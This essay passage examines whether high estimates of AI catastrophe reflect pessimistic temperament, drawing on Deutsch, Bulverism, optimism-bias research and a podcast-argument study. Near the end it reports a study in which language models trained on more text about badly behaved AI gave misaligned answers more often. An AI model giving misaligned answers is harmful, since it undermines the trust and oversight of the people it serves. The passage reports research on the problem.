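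Thorstad argues that pessimism of this kind weakens the case for reducing the risk. Suppose that every century carries the same risk, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv, whatever r is. Cutting it by one percentage point adds 0.01v/r, which is a twentieth of v when r is 20 per cent and half of v when r is 2 per cent, because surviving this century is worth more when the following centuries are safer. The argument fails if the risk is high now and will soon fall. Many people who worry about AI believe that it will, but Thorstad finds this questionable.

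The philosopher in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) was making a claim about what a reduction in risk is worth, and someone in despair could accept it. Anyone who read only the title would probably think he was recommending a cheerful outlook.

For Deutsch, optimism is the doctrine that there is "no fundamental barrier, no law of nature or supernatural decree, preventing progress". A pessimist is therefore someone who believes in such a barrier, and that person can still be cheerful. Deutsch adds that optimism is "also a stance towards the future", because nearly all failures and successes are yet to come, so it is more than a theory about past failures. But looking for solutions is still different from expecting to find them in time.

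Deutsch himself warns that people are responding too slowly to a soluble problem, climate change. He told Horgan that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is essential, and complained that people were delaying it for fear of distracting from cuts in emissions. It would be odd to call this warning pessimistic.

Yampolskiy is a pessimist in Deutsch's sense, because he thinks that controlling a superintelligence permanently is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky's forecast is as bleak as almost anyone's, but he isn't a pessimist in that sense, because he believes people could solve alignment with enough time and retries. A follower of Deutsch who calls Yudkowsky a pessimist is using the word in some other sense.

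"Doomer" is harder to define because people use it for a forecast, a temperament and membership of a group, often all at once. In September 2026 it became a term of party politics in the United States. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and listed them as hoaxes alongside climate change and the Russia investigation. His adviser David Sacks had already portrayed the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called it a "doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

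### Explaining a forecast instead of answering it

These attacks can involve two separate mistakes. One is to infer a gloomy attitude from a high risk estimate. A cheerful surgeon may tell a patient that an operation has an even chance of killing him, because about half of similar patients died from it.

The other mistake is to reject the estimate because of the attitude behind it. Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves.

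C. S. Lewis named a common form of the fallacy "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that her husband only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he need never refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the opponent came to be so silly. Lewis answered that if a man claims to have a large bank balance, we have to check his accounts, rather than examine his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. There is a point in asking why he got it wrong only if his arithmetic turns out to be wrong.

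In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen described a related error, "mood affiliation", in which people choose a mood first and then adopt whatever views go with it. One of his examples was people who are impressed by how much cleaner air and water have become, and who play down well-supported accounts of particular environmental problems because they feel that anything pessimistic needs an answer. An admirer of technical progress can play down a warning about AI for the same reason, and someone who dislikes technology companies can make the opposite mistake.

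Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports Trump's argument that people who say AI will destroy the world "are the same people" who said it of climate change. Even if they were, the argument would work only if the earlier warnings had been false, and scientists have measured the warming. The new warning would also have to depend on the same reasoning as the old one.

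Sankar's claim that the predictions have "no rooting in a technical reality" is about the substance, and other people can check it. He also pointed out that the belief dates from the early 2000s, before today's systems existed. The worry therefore didn't begin with any study of those systems, but that doesn't make it false. Shapira takes the same early date as a reason to admire Yudkowsky, for seeing the danger two decades before the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did.

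Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in artificial intelligence in 1979, is a more interesting critic. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls the public debate a "clown show" in which people from different communities promote their own interests. But he also argues that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but not bite, that AI agents are a different matter, and that cybersecurity deserves attention now. Someone who fears extinction could accept the remark about interests but would still have to answer his other arguments.

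People who worry about AI also dismiss their opponents by pointing to their motives. Shapira says that those who accuse Yudkowsky of calling for violence are "motivated not to scrutinize themselves hard", and that AI executives protect their views by avoiding debate. He may be right about these motives, but the executives could still be right about AI.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen considers the programmer John Carmack, who refuses to discuss whether a small group might one day find a cheap and simple way to cause a global catastrophe. Nielsen wondered whether this was motivated reasoning but decided that Carmack was too honest for that. He suspects that intuitions come from training, since physicists and chemists learn how much potential lies hidden in matter, while economists learn about scarcity. This is only a guess,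 but unlike a diagnosis of gloom or greed, it doesn't presuppose which side is wrong.

### When temperament is evidence

Most people can't check the arguments about AI themselves and have to rely partly on experts who can, so it matters whether those experts tend to exaggerate.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A level-headed expert would warn of the danger in 80 per cent of the cases where it was real and in 20 per cent of the cases where it wasn't. A warning from that expert is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, and the reader's estimate rises to about 31 per cent. A habitual alarmist would give a warning in 90 per cent of the real cases and 80 per cent of the others, so the alarmist's warning would raise the reader's estimate only to about 11 per cent.

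Learning that an expert is an alarmist should therefore lead the reader to discount most of the warning. It should not lower the reader's estimate below 10 per cent, because an alarmist's warning is nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but that doesn't make it evidence of safety. The reader should likewise discount reassurance from someone who is always cheerful. This applies only when the reader is taking someone's word. If the reader can follow the expert's argument, the expert's temperament no longer matters much.

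Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, two of the founders of Mechanize, give a subtler reason for distrust. They find it suspicious that people who fear AI reach the same conclusion by so many different routes, whereas economists give much the same few arguments against tariffs. The suspicion is fair, since people who start from a conclusion do collect arguments for it. But economists have had centuries of trade to study, which may be why their arguments are so similar. People who are relaxed about AI also have varied reasons. Some think alignment will be easy, and others think it will be hard but that people can control the systems anyway.

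Psychologists measure this attitude with a standard questionnaire, the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985. They revised it with Michael Bridges in 1994, partly because critics thought it measured neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset, as much as optimism. The revised version has six scored statements and four fillers. People rate their agreement from 0 to 4 with statements such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will". The tester reverses the ratings of the three pessimistic statements and adds up all six scored ratings, for a total between 0 and 24.

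Nearly all the scored statements are about the person's own life. Someone with a happy marriage and a good job could score 24 and still think civilisation is unlikely to survive the century.

The best-known research on optimistic forecasts is also about personal life. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average they thought they were more likely than others to have the good experiences and less likely to have the bad ones. They couldn't all be right, and Weinstein called the pattern unrealistic optimism. Telling students about other people's advantages and precautions reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

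Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that unbiased people could give such answers. Suppose that 5 students in 100 will get a disease, and that each student knows whether they will. The average risk is 5 per cent. The 95 healthy students correctly say that their risk is slightly below average, which they mark as −1 on a scale from −3 to 3. The other five correctly say that their risk is far above average and mark 3, the highest answer. The average answer is −0.8, which makes the class look optimistic.

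Tali Sharot and colleagues tried a different method in 2011. Their volunteers estimated their own chances of various misfortunes, learned how often these happen to people like them, and estimated again. They revised their answers more when the news was better than they expected than when it was worse. Harris, Hahn and others replied that unbiased people could produce this result too, because of how the experimenters sorted good news from bad. Sharot's group defended the finding with new tests, and her critics then found similar lopsided revisions for events that were neither good nor bad.

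This research doesn't establish that people are naturally biased towards hope about AI, because the volunteers were judging their own lives and the statistical dispute continues. Nor has gloom been shown to make people more accurate. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported in 1979 that depressed students were better than others at judging how much control they had over a light. When Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the work with larger samples in 2022, they did not find the effect.

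Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues reported in 2022 that German and Chinese adults with higher neuroticism scores tended to be more afraid of AI. But their questionnaire measured fear partly by asking how far people agreed that "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". A calm person who thought extinction likely would therefore have scored higher for fear than a calm person who didn't. The scale mixes forecasts with attitudes, which a study of whether high risk estimates show pessimism would have to keep separate.

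A better test would give something like the Life Orientation Test to people who know the arguments, and collect their probabilities separately. Even if the gloomier people gave higher estimates, the cheerful people's estimates might be too low. A high estimate might also cause the gloom. Nielsen had spent years working on AI before he came to fear it, and he describes the conflict that followed as "sometimes gut-wrenching". If a questionnaire had shown him to be pessimistic at that point, his pessimism might have been an effect of his conclusion rather than its cause.

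### What the two sides disagree about

To learn why people differ, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, broke down the arguments in interviews about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which appeared between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. The models sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

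The researchers classed 87 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk as optimistic and 106 as pessimistic. They paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, giving 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, they looked for where the arguments diverged and set aside any disagreement that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. They called the remaining disagreements roots. They then compared the share of roots that involved each kind of premise with the share expected if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

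| Root disagreement about existential risk | Share found | Share expected |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the risks are overstated, and Yampolskiy agree about how capable AI is now and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether many good AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one, so that people would get another try.

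So the two sides mostly want the same things but expect different outcomes. This finding is useful because people can investigate causes and check some forecasts. The method can also detect disputes about values, which made up about a third of the disagreements in debates about AI companions. However, the researchers had too few conclusions on that topic to rule out chance as the reason for the higher share.

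The result doesn't rule out temperament, because gloomy people would presumably make gloomy forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views, and they analyse what people said in public, which may differ from the reasoning that privately persuaded them. The speakers were all guests on one podcast, and most were experts. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of pairs provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. The researchers allowed for this in their error margins.

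They also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47 on average), perhaps because pessimists felt they had to argue their case more fully. This is some evidence against the idea that they were only expressing a mood, though people can also build elaborate arguments for what they already feel. The researchers call the variable that separates the two groups "attitude", but it measures what speakers concluded about AI, not how they felt.

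Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence can't resolve. Trump's list of hoaxes shows how this can happen. Once people take a forecast as a sign that its author belongs to one party, supporters of the other have a reason to reject it before hearing the argument.

### People who don't fit the labels

Shapira puts the chance of doom by 2050 at 50 per cent. By doom he means that humanity permanently loses more than 99 per cent of the value its future could have had. Yet he calls himself a techno-optimist about the near future. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he tells the podcast host Peter Clarke that he would rather be alive now than at any other time, and that if he were in hospital he would want his doctors to use the latest AI. He compares the economy to Icarus, who flies ever higher until the sun melts his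 wings. On this forecast, things keep improving until AI systems become better than people at steering events, and then they become irreversibly worse.

Clarke was puzzled that people with such estimates don't act terrified. Shapira answered that a 50 per cent chance of doom still leaves a 50 per cent chance that he will need a pension. He has children, saves for retirement, and enjoys some luxuries sooner than he otherwise would. Cowen has suggested that people like Shapira ought to bet against the American economy, but that would be a bad bet if the Icarus forecast is right, because the economy would do well until it was too late for anyone to collect. People with high estimates can therefore be accused of hysteria if they sound upset and of insincerity if they don't.

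Shapira's figure of 50 per cent, however, is partly a forecast and partly a way of taking sides. He says that he would be comfortable moving it by tens of percentage points, and that he uses it partly to show how overconfident he thinks people are when they say 0.01 per cent. He actually defends the weaker claim that the chance is in double figures.

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI news, told Shapira that his own risk estimate was probably zero, or 5 per cent at the high end. His estimate is this low even though he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and gives a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 every human being will have exchanged a biological body for a silicon one. He also allows that all biological creatures might die, which some people would call doom. He has stopped calling himself an accelerationist because he found the movement's interest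 in replacing humanity "icky". He rejects the usual doom scenario as a "perpetual motion machine", since somebody has to build and pay for every data centre. Yampolskiy uses the same comparison for the hope of permanent control.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk thought Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was too pessimistic about AI, since Soares was sure it would try to kill us, but "really optimistic" that public policy could stop anyone from building it. If pessimism were a single disposition, Soares should have been pessimistic about governments too. Mounk's guest, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, agreed with Mounk and compared Soares to the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who in Mallaby's view exaggerated both how badly off poor countries were and what aid could do. Mallaby called this the usual posture of people who want radical action from governments.

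Mallaby may be right about the attitude. But Soares's case requires only that a treaty could work, and someone can believe this without expecting governments to sign one. Here too, the word "optimistic" does not distinguish between believing a problem can be solved and expecting that it will be.

The clearest case is the blogger Richard Meadows, who explains his position in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. He had announced that he was no longer an AI doomer, and hundreds of readers replied. He accepts Deutsch's thesis, which makes him an optimist by Deutsch's definition, and he doubts that current language models will lead to AGI. But he then talked to Masrani and Chugg, the two Popperians who had debated Shapira. Masrani argued that a human with a computer is already nearly equal to an AGI, because both have to wait for experiments in the physical world. Chugg disagreed,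 arguing that people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads, at the speed of a brain.

Meadows sided with Chugg and thought that a machine with every book ever written could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed an experiment. By the end he had moved slightly closer to the doomers and decided it was reasonable "to be cautious this one time", although Deutsch rejects the precautionary principle. Meadows kept his general doctrine but changed his mind about how much faster a machine might think.

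### Whether gloomy forecasts fulfil themselves

A more practical complaint is that pessimism helps to cause the disaster it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described this mechanism in 1948 with the example of a financially sound bank. Depositors hear a false rumour that the bank is about to fail, and it fails because they withdraw their money.

Deutsch argues that people who blame fate stop looking for solutions. Whether a forecast about AI has this effect depends on what people do when they believe it. His argument is strongest against the doctrine that no solution exists, because that doctrine makes the search pointless. It is much weaker against a high risk estimate. If research could lower the chance of catastrophe from 90 to 85 per cent, it would prevent as much expected harm as research that lowered it from 10 to 5. But someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of disaster sees almost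 no room for improvement, and in practice may give up just as a fatalist would.

Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling also depends on what it is about. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms were more careful when they were pessimistic about the technology, but pessimism about each other ruined them. "Somebody else will build it anyway" is therefore more likely to be self-fulfilling than "it could kill us all".

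A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Nielsen calls this one of the "persuasion paradoxes" of existential risk, because a strong enough argument that AI will cause a catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it. Something like this happened when people acted on the warning about CFCs and the ozone layer. The forecast then looks too gloomy, although it may have been right about what would have happened if people had ignored it. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by giving two estimates, one for the present course and one for the course they recommend.

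Low expectations discourage some people and motivate others. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied students who prepared for a test by imagining everything that could go wrong, a habit the psychologists called defensive pessimism. These students did as well as the optimists when left alone, but did worse when the experimenters reassured them that they would do well. The stakes of a test are far lower than those of the end of the world, but the result counts against the simple rule that low expectations lead to poor performance.

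With AI there is a stranger mechanism, because language models learn from what people write about AI. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models on different amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. More text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse. More text about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and some of the effect remained after later training. The models were small, and developers could respond by choosing their training data more carefully. The writer's attitude also makes no difference to this mechanism, since models learn from cheerful novelists' stories about dangerous robots as well as from worried researchers' warnings.

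### Hope without a favourable forecast

If an estimate of 50 per cent is accurate, people still have to decide how to live with it. Popper's duty of optimism required them to fight for a better world without predicting that they would get one. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt reaches a similar conclusion starting from pessimism in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), with climate change as her main case. She distinguishes pessimism from fatalism and argues that people can act because a cause is worth it, without assuming that things will turn out well. This kind of hope doesn't need good odds, but it does need some uncertainty, so it would be of little use to anyone who believed that the outcome was already fixed.

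Soares gave practical advice on the same subject in 2015, in a series of essays about working without guilt. He imagined that people have a "grim-o-meter", a dial that sets how grim they feel, and that many connect it to the state of the world. He advised them to disconnect it, because the world's problems are so large that the dial would stay at its maximum for a lifetime, and permanent grimness doesn't help anyone solve them. The mood of a person who follows this advice has almost no connection to their forecast. If Soares follows it himself, his mood can't be reliably inferred from his risk estimate, or his estimate from his mood.

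Yudkowsky's own answer was darker. In a half-joking essay of April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He no longer expected to win, so he proposed measuring success by how much an action raised the odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds counting the same. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would then earn about as much dignity as going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. This lets people who expect to lose see that their work matters. In that essay, gloomy temperament describes Yudkowsky much better than Deutsch's doctrine does, but he was still recommending effort. However, the measure would be a poor guide to spending money, because going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 adds about 167 times as much to the chance of survival.
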